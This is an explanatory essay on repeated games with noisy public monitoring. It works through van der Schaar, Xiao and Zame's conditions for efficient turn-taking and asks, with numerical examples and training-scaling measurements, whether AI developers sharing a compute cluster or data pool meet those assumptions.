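# Can chosen monitoring make impatient AI developers share a compute or data pool efficiently?

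## Why is a shared pool hard to use efficiently, and how can repetition help?

The theory of repeated games studies people or firms who meet again and again, each looking after its own interests, with no court to enforce a deal between them. It took shape between the 1950s and the 1970s, and economists have since applied it to cartels, business partnerships and contests. Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, applied it to a resource that works well for only one user at a time. They also added a designer, absent from most earlier models, who decides how closely to watch the users and what to announce, and who bears the cost of accurate monitoring.

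Their examples are a prisoner's dilemma, a contest and a packet server. AI developers who share a pool of compute or data may face the same problem, since each wants more of the pool than the others want it to have.

### One cluster, one meeting

Suppose two developers share one cluster. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to use the cluster or stay out. If only one uses it, that developer gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both use it at once, their jobs interfere so much that each gets 1.

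| | B stays out | B uses the cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **A uses the cluster** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's payoff comes first. The layout follows a modified prisoner's dilemma in the 2013 paper, which writes B for the 10 and b for the 1. The paper gives the players a small positive payoff when both hold back, but zero seems more natural for an idle cluster, and this choice doesn't affect anything below.

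Suppose the developers meet only once. A gets 0 by holding back. By using the cluster, A gets 10 if B holds back and 1 if B uses it too. Using the cluster is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both use it. Together they get 2, when they would have got 10 if only one of them had used it.

Tossing a coin for the cluster doesn't help much, because nobody can make the loser stay off it. The winner would get 10 if the loser stayed off, but the loser would get 0 that way and 1 by using the cluster too.

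If both developers hold back, the cluster is wasted, so mutual restraint is not the good outcome it is in the textbook prisoner's dilemma. The developers get the full payoff of 10 only when one of them has the cluster alone. Van der Schaar and colleagues base their whole analysis on a general form of this, the interference assumption, under which anything other than one party's preferred exclusive use lowers the weighted total payoff. This assumption is strong, and a cluster that splits cleanly in two would violate it. Where it holds, both developers can do well only by taking turns, which would bring them about 5 each per turn instead of 1.

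### What a future adds

Now suppose the same two developers face the same choice every week. A rota names one of them as the active developer each week, and the other should stay out. The inactive developer still has the same short-term reason to use the pool, but by doing so it now risks losing the gains from sharing in later weeks.

How much a developer has to lose depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one turn later. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next week counts as 9 today. δ can be low because the developer is impatient, because the pool may not survive until next week, or both. Renault and Tomala (2011), in *General properties of long-run supergames*, a survey of repeated games, note that one can read 1 − δ as the probability that the game ends at the current turn, which makes the expected number of turns 1/(1 − δ). If a developer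 weighs next week at 0.95 and sees a 90 percent chance that the pool will survive until then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

To compare streams of payoffs, theorists convert them into averages:

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the payoff this turn, u₁ the payoff next turn, and so on. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single turn, so 5 every week averages 5. Under strict alternation the developer who goes first averages 10/(1 + δ) and the other 10δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 that is 5.26 and 4.74 (own calculation). Going first is worth something, though not much to patient developers, and the two averages always add up to 10.

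If everyone can see who used the cluster, a simple threat keeps the rota going: once either developer uses the cluster out of turn, both use it every turn from then on. An inactive developer who respects the rota averages 10δ/(1 + δ), while one who uses the cluster out of turn gets 1 now and 1 every turn after. Respecting the rota is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/9 (own calculation), so even a developer that cares very little about next week would comply.

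The minimum δ is this low because a developer gains so little by intruding. If joint use gave each developer a payoff of 4 instead of 1, the same calculation would require δ of at least 2/3. Van der Schaar and colleagues start from the paradox that ruinous competition in the short run makes efficient sharing easier in the long run.

Economists know the general version as the folk theorem. If players are patient and observe every action, any feasible division of payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure with everyone else acting against it. In the cluster example, a developer can always secure 1 by using the machine every turn. Sufficiently patient developers could therefore sustain a 7–3 split of the 10 as well as an even one. In the proof, the players agree on a sequence of actions and punish anyone who departs from it. Renault and Tomala remark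 that the proof directly shows how much the result depends on perfect observation.

Real cartels have used rotas like this. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) mentions sellers of high-voltage switchgear who used a "phases of the moon" system to decide whose turn it was to bid low. A low bid out of turn would have been easy to spot.

### When nobody sees the cheating itself

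Green and Porter studied a harder case, in which firms agree to restrict output to keep the price up, but no firm can observe how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak, so a low price might mean either that a firm cheated or that demand fell.

Their firms handle this with a trigger price. While the price stays above it, each firm keeps to the restricted output. When the price drops below it, a price war begins: each firm produces what it would in ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then returns to the restricted output. A firm that secretly produces more gains today but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the two effects balance.

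In this equilibrium, price wars break out even though no firm ever cheats and every firm knows this. Green and Porter give two reasons why firms fight them despite knowing that the low price came from weak demand. During a price war, each firm is already making its best response to the others, so it can't gain by stopping. And if firms routinely overlooked low prices, they would no longer profit from restraint in normal times.

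The wars are expensive. In one illustration with weekly prices, the trigger goes off in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year and firms spend about a fifth of all weeks fighting (own calculation). Green and Porter say these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, and they regard the similarity as presumptive evidence that the cartel worked this way.

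Later work calls the price a public signal, meaning something that everybody learns after each turn and that depends, with some noise, on what they all did. For the cluster, the signal might be an announcement of "good" or "bad" after every turn. A public strategy picks a developer's action using only the record of past announcements. Such strategies form a perfect public equilibrium if, after any record, no developer could do better by abandoning its strategy while the others kept to theirs. The word "perfect" excludes bluffs, since a threat counts only if the developers who would have to carry it out would want to do so when the time came.

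The restriction to public strategies is less limiting than it looks. *Efficient outcomes in repeated games with limited monitoring* (van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame, 2015) points out that a player whose partners all go by the public signal loses nothing by doing the same. More awkwardly, the model treats payoffs as expected values and assumes that players don't use the information in their own results, perhaps because those results arrive only at the end. An active developer that expected 10 and got 1 would surely suspect an intruder, whatever the announcement was.

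The arithmetic of deterrence is now simple. Say that a bad signal follows with probability f when the inactive developer stays out, and with the higher probability d when it barges in. Its continuation payoff, meaning the average it can expect from the next turn on, is w(good) after a good signal and w(bad) after a bad one. Staying out is worthwhile if

δ × (d − f) × (w(good) − w(bad)) ≥ (1 − δ) × 1

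where the 1 on the right is the intruder's immediate gain. Patience and detection can partly stand in for each other. With f = 0.1 and d = 0.5, a developer with δ = 0.9 needs a gap of only 0.28 between the two continuation payoffs. At δ = 0.5 the gap must be 2.5, a quarter of everything the cluster produces (own calculation).

In Green and Porter, the gap comes from a price war, which hurts everyone. The equivalent for the cluster would be a turn of joint use after every bad signal. At these probabilities, one such turn is enough to deter very patient developers. But one compliant turn in ten produces a bad signal by mistake, so over the long run one turn is wasted on joint use for every ten good ones, and the average total falls from 10 to about 9.3 (own calculation). Neither more patience nor a milder punishment would eliminate this loss, though a milder punishment would reduce it, because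 the punishment still has to outweigh the intruder's gain of 1.

### How much patience can buy

The loss comes from punishing both developers at once. If the bad signal instead moved some of one developer's future turns to the other, the cluster would still produce 10 every turn. Noise would then shift value between the developers without destroying any. But this would deter cheating only if the signal carried some information about who cheated.

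This is roughly the idea behind the best-known positive result for noisy monitoring. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which the folk theorem still holds when players see only a public signal. Its central condition is that, for each pair of players, there is a way of playing from which no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. Cheating by A can then be statistically distinguished from cheating by B, even if no single observation proves either.

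Given that, sufficiently patient players can get as close to full efficiency as they like. Levine and colleagues apply this broad result to partnerships, oligopolies and relations between an employer and an agent, but its requirements are hard to meet for someone running a pool.

According to van der Schaar and colleagues, the number of possible signals must be at least the combined number of actions available to any two players, minus one. Two developers who can only use the cluster or stay out would need at least three signals, so "good" and "bad" would not be enough. If each could choose among ten levels of use, they would need at least nineteen (own calculation).

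The theorem also gives no useful bound on how patient developers must be. It shows that each target short of full efficiency can be reached if δ is close enough to 1, but targets nearer full efficiency may require a δ nearer 1. It therefore doesn't show what is possible at the δ of a developer that discounts heavily or doubts that the pool will last the year. Nor does it show that exact efficiency is possible at any δ.

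Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, had already shown that patience alone sometimes can't make up for a crude signal. Two partners put effort into a joint venture, which either succeeds or fails. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and effort *a* reduces that partner's payoff by *qa*², where *q* measures how unpleasant work is. Neither sees how hard the other works. The table uses *q* = 2.8, the value in the paper's illustration (own calculations from the paper's formulas).

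| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One meeting only | 0.18 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Best repeated equilibrium | 0.50 | 100% | 0.300 |
| Efficient | 0.36 | 71% | 0.357 |

Repetition gets the partners only about a third of the way from the one-meeting payoff to the efficient one. The ceiling of 0.300 comes from the formula 1 − q/4, which doesn't contain the discount factor δ, so partners with δ = 0.999 face the same ceiling as partners with a much lower δ. The ceiling disappears only if they stop discounting entirely, and efficient payoffs then become attainable all at once.

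A given cut in effort lowers the chance of success by the same amount whichever partner makes it, so the partners can't tell from a failure who slacked. They can only respond by punishing both, which destroys value. At the efficient effort, honest partners would fail 29 percent of the time and would keep setting off the punishment. In the best equilibrium, they avoid this by working more than is efficient, to the point where the venture can't fail unless somebody slacks. The threat of punishment then deters slacking without ever being carried out, but the excess effort is itself a loss.

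Radner and colleagues explain the general problem in terms of rewards. A player whom nobody can watch perfectly needs a reward after good outcomes as well as a punishment after bad ones. If both players need rewards after the same outcome, it must be possible to make both better off, which is impossible at an efficient point. When only one player needs watching, as with an employer and an agent, the agent's reward can come out of the employer's share without any loss of efficiency.

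A pool with a rota looks more like the second case. The active developer already has its best possible outcome and gains nothing by deviating, so with two developers, a bad signal is evidence only against the one who should have stayed out. The signal can also be designed, unlike a market price or a failed venture, because somebody decides what to log, how carefully to check it and what to publish. Could whoever makes those choices get developers who are not especially patient to share a pool well, using only the signals "good" and "bad"?

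## What did van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame prove?

Impatient developers can share a pool efficiently if it meets some demanding conditions. Van der Schaar and colleagues proved that players who interfere badly enough with each other can share a resource with no loss, using only two signals, once δ passes a threshold set by the payoffs and the signal probabilities. In the earlier two-developer cluster, a developer gets 10 from exclusive use and 1 from joint use. If the signal is bad 10 percent of the time after correct use and 50 percent of the time after cheating, the threshold is about 0.66 (own calculation). A developer with that δ values a payoff five turns away at only about an eighth as much as an immediate one.

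### From actions to announcements

Most models of noisy monitoring start from the signal probabilities. The 2013 paper starts further back, with three steps between what players do and what they hear. The players' actions *a* produce an outcome *z*, partly by luck. A measuring device turns the outcome into a reading *x*. An announcement rule then turns the reading into the public signal *y*. Any of these steps can add noise, and the probability that the players hear *y* after actions *a* is

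ρ(y | a) = Σ ψ(y | x) × φ(x | z) × π(z | a)

where the sum runs over all outcomes and readings. Here π describes how the cluster behaves, φ how the device behaves and ψ how the designer reports. The designer picks φ and ψ, which together make up the monitoring structure, but has no control over π.

Suppose an intruder's job causes a temperature spike half the time, while correct use never does. A sensor is right nine times in ten about whether there was a spike, and the designer announces "bad" whenever the sensor reports one. After correct use, a bad signal comes only from sensor errors, so its probability is 0.1. After an intrusion, the probability of a bad signal is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. These are the probabilities in the opening example.

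A perfect sensor would give the same probabilities if the designer deliberately reversed one announcement in ten (own calculation). The developers would face the same game, because only the end result ρ matters to them. The choice would still matter to the designer, because the two arrangements may differ in cost and in how much they reveal to whoever reads the sensor.

### What the theorem takes for granted

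Each player must have one combination of actions that it likes best. In the cluster, each developer most prefers to use the machine while everyone else stays out. Uⱼ(i) is developer j's payoff in a turn when developer i has the machine to itself, so U₁(1) is 10 and U₂(1) is 0.

The interference assumption then has an exact form. There must be positive weights λ, one for each developer, such that the weighted total payoff is 1 whenever somebody has preferred exclusive use, and less than 1 after any other combination of actions. In the cluster each weight is 1/10. Exclusive use gives a weighted total of 1, joint use gives 0.2 and an idle machine gives 0. (There is also a technical requirement that the developers' preferred payoff lists be linearly independent, which almost always holds when the number of actions is finite.)

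There are exactly two signals, and both can occur whatever the players do, so a bad signal never proves that anyone cheated. Every inactive player can gain by cheating in some way, and any cheating that benefits the player must make the bad signal more likely. The signal doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of cheating or detect deviations that don't benefit the player. Which signal counts as bad can depend on whose turn it is.

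That is far less than the 1994 folk theorem asks of a signal. But it matters a great deal how much likelier cheating makes the bad signal, and van der Schaar and colleagues measure this with the temptation-to-detection ratio:

α(i, j) = the largest value of (j's immediate gain) / (rise in the probability of a bad signal)

where i is the active developer, j is an inactive one, and "largest" covers every profitable way for j to cheat. In the cluster, an intruder gains 1 and raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.4, so α is 2.5.

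Because α depends on the worst case, small cheating that is hard to detect can matter more than flagrant cheating. Suppose an intruder could also run a small job that gains it 0.3 and raises the probability of a bad signal by only 0.05. The ratio of gain to added probability for that job is 6, so α is now 6, however well the monitoring catches full-scale intrusions (own calculation).

The second ratio, β, concerns inactive developers who pay something to make their record look better than it would under plain compliance:

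β(i, j) = the smallest value of (j's immediate loss) / (fall in the probability of a bad signal)

If no action has this effect, β is infinite. This happens in the simple cluster, where an inactive developer has no action more innocent than staying out.

### The four conditions

The first condition concerns the size of the reward for a good signal. It must be large enough to deter cheating, yet too small to make buying a clean record worthwhile:

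α(i, j) ≤ β(i, j) for every active i and inactive j

Multiplying the gap between the inactive developer's continuation payoffs, w(good) − w(bad), by δ/(1 − δ) expresses it in units of current payoff. This scaled gap must be at least α to deter every kind of cheating, and at most β to keep developers from giving up current payoff for a better record. Both conditions can hold only if α doesn't exceed β.

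For example, suppose an inactive developer could spend 0.1 on a filter that halves its false alarms, from 10 percent to 5 percent. β would be 0.1/0.05, or 2, which is below the α of 2.5. Any reward large enough to keep developers off the cluster would also induce them to buy the filter, and the purchase would use up part of the total (own calculation). If the filter cost 0.2, β would be 4, and a reward could keep developers off the cluster without inducing them to buy it.

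The second condition is about the active developer. It must lose more by provoking a bad signal than it would gain later from one:

Uᵢ(i) − (i's payoff from the other action) ≥ (1/λᵢ) × Σ λⱼ α(i, j) × (rise in the probability of a bad signal)

for every other action open to i, with the sum over the inactive developers. It seems odd that the developer with exclusive use would want a bad signal, but it follows from how the punishments work, which the worked example below should make clear.

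The third condition sets the payoff floor, μ. No developer's long-run payoff can fall below what it gets while inactive plus α times the probability of a good signal under correct use. Write fⱼ for the probability of a false alarm when j is active. Then

μᵢ ≥ the largest value, over the other developers j, of Uᵢ(j) + α(j, i) × (1 − fⱼ)

In the cluster this is 0 + 2.5 × 0.9, or 2.25. The reason is simplest to see for a developer whose standing is already as low as the rules allow. It is owed an average of μ and must sit this turn out, earning 0. To keep the promise, its continuation payoffs must average μ/δ. They must also differ by at least α(1 − δ)/δ between a good and a bad signal, or it would cheat. The payoff after a bad signal therefore lies (1 − f) × α(1 − δ)/δ below the average, and it can't be lower than μ, since μ is the floor:

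μ/δ − (1 − f) × α(1 − δ)/δ ≥ μ

After multiplying by δ and collecting terms, we can cancel (1 − δ) from both sides, which leaves μ ≥ (1 − f)α. The floor therefore doesn't depend on δ. More patient developers need a smaller gap between the two continuation payoffs, but the rise in their promised payoff while they wait shrinks in the same proportion.

Only the fourth condition involves patience:

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + S/T)

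S = 1 − Σ λᵢμᵢ

T = Σᵢ [λᵢUᵢ(i) + Σⱼ λⱼ α(i, j) fᵢ] − 1

The inner sum again covers the developers who are inactive when i is active. S is the share of the pool's value that remains after every developer has received the floor. T is roughly the excess demand for the pool. It equals what the developers would get if all of them could have exclusive use at once, plus an allowance for false alarms, minus the total of 1 that is available. A larger S lowers the required δ, and a larger T raises it. In the cluster, the two floors take 4.5 of the 10, so S is 0.55. T is 2 × 1.025 − 1, or 1.05. The threshold is therefore 0.656 (own calculation).

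Van der Schaar and colleagues write in both versions of the paper that the threshold decreases in μ, but under their formula it increases. For example, raising both floors in the cluster from 2.25 to 3 raises the threshold from 0.656 to 0.724 (own calculation). This seems to be a slip in the wording, because their conclusion that the threshold is lowest when the floors are lowest agrees with the formula.

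Their central result is about the set of efficient payoffs that give every developer at least the floor. Apart from a technical restriction on the set's shape, it is self-generating if and only if the four conditions hold. Self-generating means that any payoff in the set can be delivered by giving one developer a turn now and promising payoffs from the same set afterwards. Every payoff in a self-generating set is achievable in a perfect public equilibrium. If the first or second condition fails, no δ below 1 allows an efficient equilibrium in which every developer gets turns.

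The conditions can fail even when sharing would work under perfect observation. If joint use gave each developer 4 instead of 1, perfect observation would still let them share the cluster at a δ of 2/3. With the noisy signal, however, α would rise to 10 and each developer's floor to 9. The two floors would add up to 18, which exceeds the total of 10, so no efficient equilibrium would exist at any δ. The stealthy little job has the same effect, since an α of 6 gives each developer a floor of 5.4, or 10.8 together (own calculations). Ruinous competition helps because it reduces what an intruder gains, which lowers the floors and leaves more room to reward and punish.

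### Why the punishments cost nothing

In Radner and colleagues' partnership, both partners had to be punished for the same failure. In the cluster, the inactive developer loses some future turns to the active one after a bad signal, but whoever holds the next turn still produces 10.

In an efficient equilibrium, the players must give some player preferred exclusive use after every possible record of signals, including a long run of bad ones, because every other combination of actions lowers the weighted total. They can't even threaten a price war, because both signals are always possible and a threat tied to either one would sooner or later be carried out by mistake.

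With three or more developers, the signal doesn't show which of the inactive ones cheated, if any did. After a bad signal, all the inactive developers lose future value, even those who didn't cheat. The active developer receives that value, so none is wasted.

It also makes the arrangement hard to renegotiate. Green and Porter's firms would all be better off if they agreed to cancel a price war. Here, the developer who gained from the bad signal would refuse. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2007) had made the same point about efficient equilibria in general, showing that there is no history after which all the players would prefer a different equilibrium. The theorem rules out only unanimous preference for a change, so a majority might still want one. In a pool of five, for example, four inactive developers could all want to disregard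 a bad signal.

### How the algorithm picks the next user

Van der Schaar and colleagues also give the strategy itself, as a calculation that every developer can do separately after each announcement. It starts from a target for each developer, meaning the average payoff that the arrangement promises it from this turn on. The developers compute a score for everyone:

sᵢ = λᵢ(vᵢ − μᵢ) / [λᵢ(Uᵢ(i) − vᵢ) + Σ λⱼ α(i, j) fᵢ]

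where vᵢ is i's target and the sum covers the others. The score rises as the target moves up from the floor towards the developer's best possible payoff. The highest score gets the turn, and in a tie the developer with the higher number gets it. Van der Schaar and colleagues describe the winner as the player "most deserving" of the turn.

In the proof, if developer i takes this turn, δ must be at least 1/(1 + sᵢ) to keep i's next target above its floor. Choosing the developer with the highest score therefore means choosing the one who requires the lowest δ. Under this rule, the required δ is highest at targets where all the scores are equal, so those targets determine the threshold in the fourth condition.

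After the signal, the developers update the targets. An inactive developer j first gets credit for what it is still owed:

rⱼ = [vⱼ − (1 − δ)Uⱼ(i)] / δ

A good signal adds α(i, j) fᵢ (1 − δ)/δ to this, and a bad one subtracts α(i, j)(1 − fᵢ)(1 − δ)/δ. The active developer's new target is whatever keeps the weighted total at 1. Under correct use, these changes average to zero, so a compliant developer neither gains nor loses from false alarms in expectation, though it may still lose from an unlucky run of signals.

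In this example, one turn in the cluster at δ = 0.8 starts from targets of (5, 5), with developer 1's figure first (own calculations for the rest of this example). Each developer's score is (5 − 2.25)/(5 + 0.25), or about 0.524. The tie goes to developer 2, who uses the cluster and gets 10, while developer 1 stays out and gets 0. Because the scores are equal, the requirement on δ is strictest here, and 1/(1 + 0.524) gives the 0.656 in the fourth condition.

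Developer 1 is owed 5/0.8, or 6.25. A good signal adds 0.0625 and a bad one subtracts 0.5625. The next targets are (6.3125, 3.6875) after a good signal and (5.6875, 4.3125) after a bad one, and each pair adds up to 10.

If developer 1 had used the cluster too, it would have gained 1 immediately, which counts as (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2 in long-run average terms. But the probability of a bad signal would have risen by 0.4, and a bad signal lowers developer 1's next target by 0.625. The expected loss is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.2, which equals the gain. Developer 1 is indifferent between using the cluster and staying out, and in the equilibrium it stays out.

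After either signal, developer 1 has the higher score in the next turn, so the punishment comes a turn later rather than as the immediate loss of a turn. Developer 1 is active during turn 2, so a bad signal after that turn counts against developer 2.

| Signal after turn 1 | Signal after turn 2 | Targets for turn 3 | Who uses the cluster in turn 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | (5.33, 4.67) | Developer 1 |
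| Good | Bad | (5.95, 4.05) | Developer 1 |
| Bad | Good | (4.55, 5.45) | Developer 2 |
| Bad | Bad | (5.17, 4.83) | Developer 1 |

If the signal after turn 1 is bad, developer 1 loses the third turn, unless another bad signal follows and counts against developer 2. The order of turns therefore isn't fixed. If two good signals come in a row, developer 1 gets two consecutive turns, which makes up for having gone second.

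In the doctoral thesis *Optimal Sequential Resource Sharing and Exchange in Multi-Agent Systems*, Xiao (2014) applied the same construction to users who share radio spectrum. Xiao reports efficiency gains of up to 200 percent and energy savings of up to 90 percent compared with the best existing policies that ignore the past. These are best cases for radio, so they are weak evidence about clusters, but they suggest that letting the schedule depend on past signals can matter a lot in practice.

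Developer 1 is exactly indifferent by design. Van der Schaar and colleagues show that if any pair of continuation payoffs deters cheating and respects the floors, then the pair that only just deters it does too. Using that pair makes the range of achievable payoffs as wide as possible, but leaves no margin for error. If cheating produced a bad signal 45 percent of the time instead of 50, developer 1's expected loss would drop to 0.175 and it would cheat. A cautious designer could run the algorithm with an α of 3 instead of 2.5, which would deter cheating at detection rates down to about 43 percent but raise the floors to 2.7 and the threshold to about 0.70 (own calculations).

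A separate theorem in the 2013 paper shows that, if the number of actions is finite, then for almost all payoffs, probabilities and targets, a small enough change to these inputs leaves the schedule the same for any number of turns specified in advance. The changes in the promises affect the schedule only later. Targets of (5, 5) are an exception, because the scores are tied. With targets of (5.01, 4.99), developer 1 would go first.

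### Why the active developer likes bad signals

In the worked turn, developer 2 can expect a future payoff of 4.3125 after a bad signal and only 3.6875 after a good one. The punishment destroys no payoff, so the active developer gains whatever the inactive one loses. In units of current payoff, the difference between a bad and a good signal is worth 2.5 to developer 2, the same as α. Developer 2 would therefore give up as much as 0.25 of current payoff for every ten percentage points it could add to the probability of a bad signal (own calculation).

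The second condition makes such manipulation unprofitable. It holds easily in the simple cluster, where the active developer's only alternative is to leave the machine idle. The developer would lose 10 by doing so, and even if an idle machine always produced a bad signal, it would gain only 2.5 × 0.9, or 2.25.

But suppose the active developer could run its job sloppily, in a way that looks like interference, losing 1 and raising the probability of a bad signal by 0.5. The condition would then fail, because it would require a loss of at least 1.25 (own calculation). Van der Schaar and colleagues prove that if the condition fails for a developer, no efficient equilibrium makes that developer active, whatever δ is.

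The temptation grows with the number of developers sharing the pool. The right-hand side of the condition sums α over all the inactive developers, because the active developer gains what each of them loses after a bad signal. With five identical developers and the same α, a bad signal would be worth 10 to the active developer, as much as a whole turn of exclusive use (own calculation).

This limits what the signal can be based on: the designer needs a reading that the active developer can't influence at little loss to itself. The active developer is often the first to notice an intrusion, but relying on its complaints can violate the condition. If complaining barely lowers its immediate payoff and makes a bad signal noticeably more likely, the left-hand side of the condition is near zero and the right-hand side isn't.

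### Where patience stops helping

For two players, van der Schaar and colleagues prove the stronger result that either no efficient payoff is achievable in equilibrium at any δ below 1, or there is a threshold δ* above which the set of efficient equilibrium payoffs stays the same. The second case applies in the cluster. From δ = 0.656 upwards, the developers can divide the 10 in any way that gives each at least 2.25 (own calculation). A 7–3 split is therefore possible, but the developers can't sustain an 8–2 split even if they hardly discount at all.

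Patience above δ* makes no new divisions possible, because the floor depends on the signal and the gains from cheating. Getting an 8–2 split would require changing the monitoring. Under the folk theorem, by contrast, more patience keeps making new divisions possible.

The proof uses the fact that with two players the efficient payoffs lie on a line. Any closed, convex set of them is therefore an interval, which two floors describe completely. With three or more players, a set of efficient payoffs can have many shapes, and the theorem covers only those that floors can describe.

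δ* is the patience needed to support the whole range of divisions, so some particular efficient division might still be possible below it. Perfect observation is a useful limiting case, although it falls outside the theorem, which assumes that both signals are always possible. As monitoring approaches perfection, the formula for δ* tends to 0.556. Yet under perfect observation, strict alternation works once δ reaches 1/9, even if the only punishment for an intruder is to sit out another turn (own calculations).

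### What an older method can find

Six years before van der Schaar and colleagues showed that exact efficiency is possible with noisy monitoring, Fudenberg and colleagues gave a general sufficient condition for it. Their result generalised work by Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell on two firms that collude repeatedly.

Their method describes the payoffs that players can reach as δ approaches 1. For each direction in the space of payoffs, they find the limit on how far players can get when no continuation payoff lies further in that direction than the target payoff. The payoffs within these limits in every direction form the limiting set. To study exact efficiency, they allow only actions that yield efficient payoffs. If the resulting set isn't empty, players can reach every payoff in its interior exactly, at some δ below 1.

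Fudenberg and colleagues' result covers far more games and signals than the 2013 theorem, but it gives no formula for the δ that a particular payoff requires, and no simple conditions on a game that guarantee the set isn't empty. Van der Schaar and colleagues provide both, along with the strategy, by narrowing the class of games. They acknowledge that their approach finds fewer equilibria.

They give an example in which they find none. Three players each choose low, medium or high, and each prefers to play high while the other two play low. When player 1 has its preferred outcome, the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.5 and 0. When player 2 does, they are 0, 1 and 0.5, and when player 3 does, they are 0.5, 0 and 1. So each player gets 0.5 when one of the other two has its preferred outcome, and 0 when the other does.

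Under these rules, α is 0.3 for the inactive player who gets 0.5, and 0.6 for the one who gets 0. The probability of a good signal under correct play is two thirds. The third condition therefore puts each player's floor at 0.5 + 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.7. The three floors add up to 2.1, but the payoffs in any turn add up to only 1.5 (own calculation), so under the new method, no set of the required kind can work.

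But van der Schaar and colleagues say the older method can be used to prove that payoffs of 0.5 each, and all efficient payoffs close to that, are achievable at some δ below 1. They don't include the calculation, and the method doesn't give the δ or the strategy.

The difference comes from the shape of the sets. A set described by floors has corners, and in each corner one player has its highest payoff while both the others are at their floors. The player getting 0.5 in that turn would also have to be at its floor, which pushes the floor up to 0.7. Fudenberg and colleagues use sets with smooth edges, so they never have to support such a corner. For a pool of three or more developers, then, efficient sharing is impossible if the first or second condition fails, but not necessarily if only the third or fourth does.

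### How much of this concerns the designer?

Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame proved less than the title of their 2013 paper suggests. Their three-step model of outcome, reading and announcement produces a single set of signal probabilities, and every theorem starts from those probabilities. No player's payoff includes the cost of monitoring. The paper does not maximise any objective for the designer, and no result identifies the best monitoring structure or shows that a more accurate one would be worth its cost. The designer's choice comes up only in the examples, a contest and a packet server, which compare a few reporting rules and thresholds.

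The formal model in the 2015 journal version no longer includes a designer. It starts with the signal probabilities, and in some of the examples an outside agency supplies the signals. In that version, van der Schaar and colleagues suggest that one could treat the agency as an extra player who moves once, at the start, and sets the rules for everyone else. They say their 2013 paper took "a few tentative steps" in that direction.

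The later version also leaves out the theorem about small changes and the three-player example. It replaces the modified prisoner's dilemma with a partnership in which two people working at once get in each other's way, so only one should work at a time. This partnership resembles that of Radner and colleagues and has the same two signals, success and failure, but the result is the opposite. Only the two-player theorem still assumes that both signals are always possible.

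Both versions leave out some of what a pool would need. They assume that all players have the same δ and know the payoffs and the signal probabilities. The algorithm needs a starting target, and the theorems don't cover how the developers would agree on one. They also don't show that developers would play the efficient equilibrium. There is another equilibrium at every δ, in which both developers use the cluster every turn, whatever the signals, and it needs no monitoring.

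## Do shared compute clusters and data pools meet the assumptions?

Shared compute clusters and data pools mostly don't meet the assumptions. A compute cluster meets the interference assumption only if the whole cluster is worth more than twice as much as half of it, and measurements suggest that it is worth less than that for most AI work. Where a job needs the whole cluster, the operator can usually enforce turns with software, without signals or punishments. Data pools fit even less well, because many developers can use the same data at once.

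### What half a cluster is worth

In the two-developer example, using the cluster together produced 2 instead of 10 because the jobs collided. An operator could avoid the collision by giving each developer half the machines. Whether this is better than taking turns depends on how much half a cluster is worth to each developer.

Suppose a share x of the cluster is worth x^γ to the developer who has it, so the whole cluster is worth 1. Two half shares are together worth 2 × (1/2)^γ = 2^(1 − γ). The table gives some values (own calculations).

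| γ | Two half shares | Four quarter shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When γ is below 1, the second half of the cluster adds less than the first, so splitting the cluster is better than taking turns. Taking turns is best only when returns are increasing, with γ above 1. When γ is exactly 1, the two are equally good, but the theorem requires every alternative to exclusive use to be strictly worse, so it doesn't apply there either.

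The server example of van der Schaar and colleagues depends on the same condition. Several users send packets through one server, and each user's payoff is its packet rate raised to a power p, divided by the delay. The text allows any p above 0. If n users split a given total rate equally, their combined payoff is n^(1 − p) times what a single user would get by sending at that total rate. The interference assumption, on which the case for taking turns rests, therefore holds only when p is above 1. The simulations in the 2015 version use 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. At 1.2, three equal users together get about 80 percent of what one user would get alone, while at 0.5 they would get 73 percent more (own calculations).

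### Large runs and small experiments

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) has the best measurements of γ for AI training. The researchers trained language models on up to 2,048 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. When they increased the number of GPUs from 128 to 2,048 and kept the work per GPU constant, each GPU's throughput fell by 37 percent because GPUs spent more time waiting for data from one another. Sixteen times as many GPUs did about ten times as much work, so γ was about 0.83. At that value, splitting a cluster in two raises its total throughput by about 12 percent (own calculations).

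They also tried spreading a fixed amount of work over more machines, as a developer in a hurry might. Training used 40 percent of the GPUs' theoretical speed on 2 eight-GPU machines but less than 15 percent on 32 such machines. That puts γ at 0.65 or below (own calculation).

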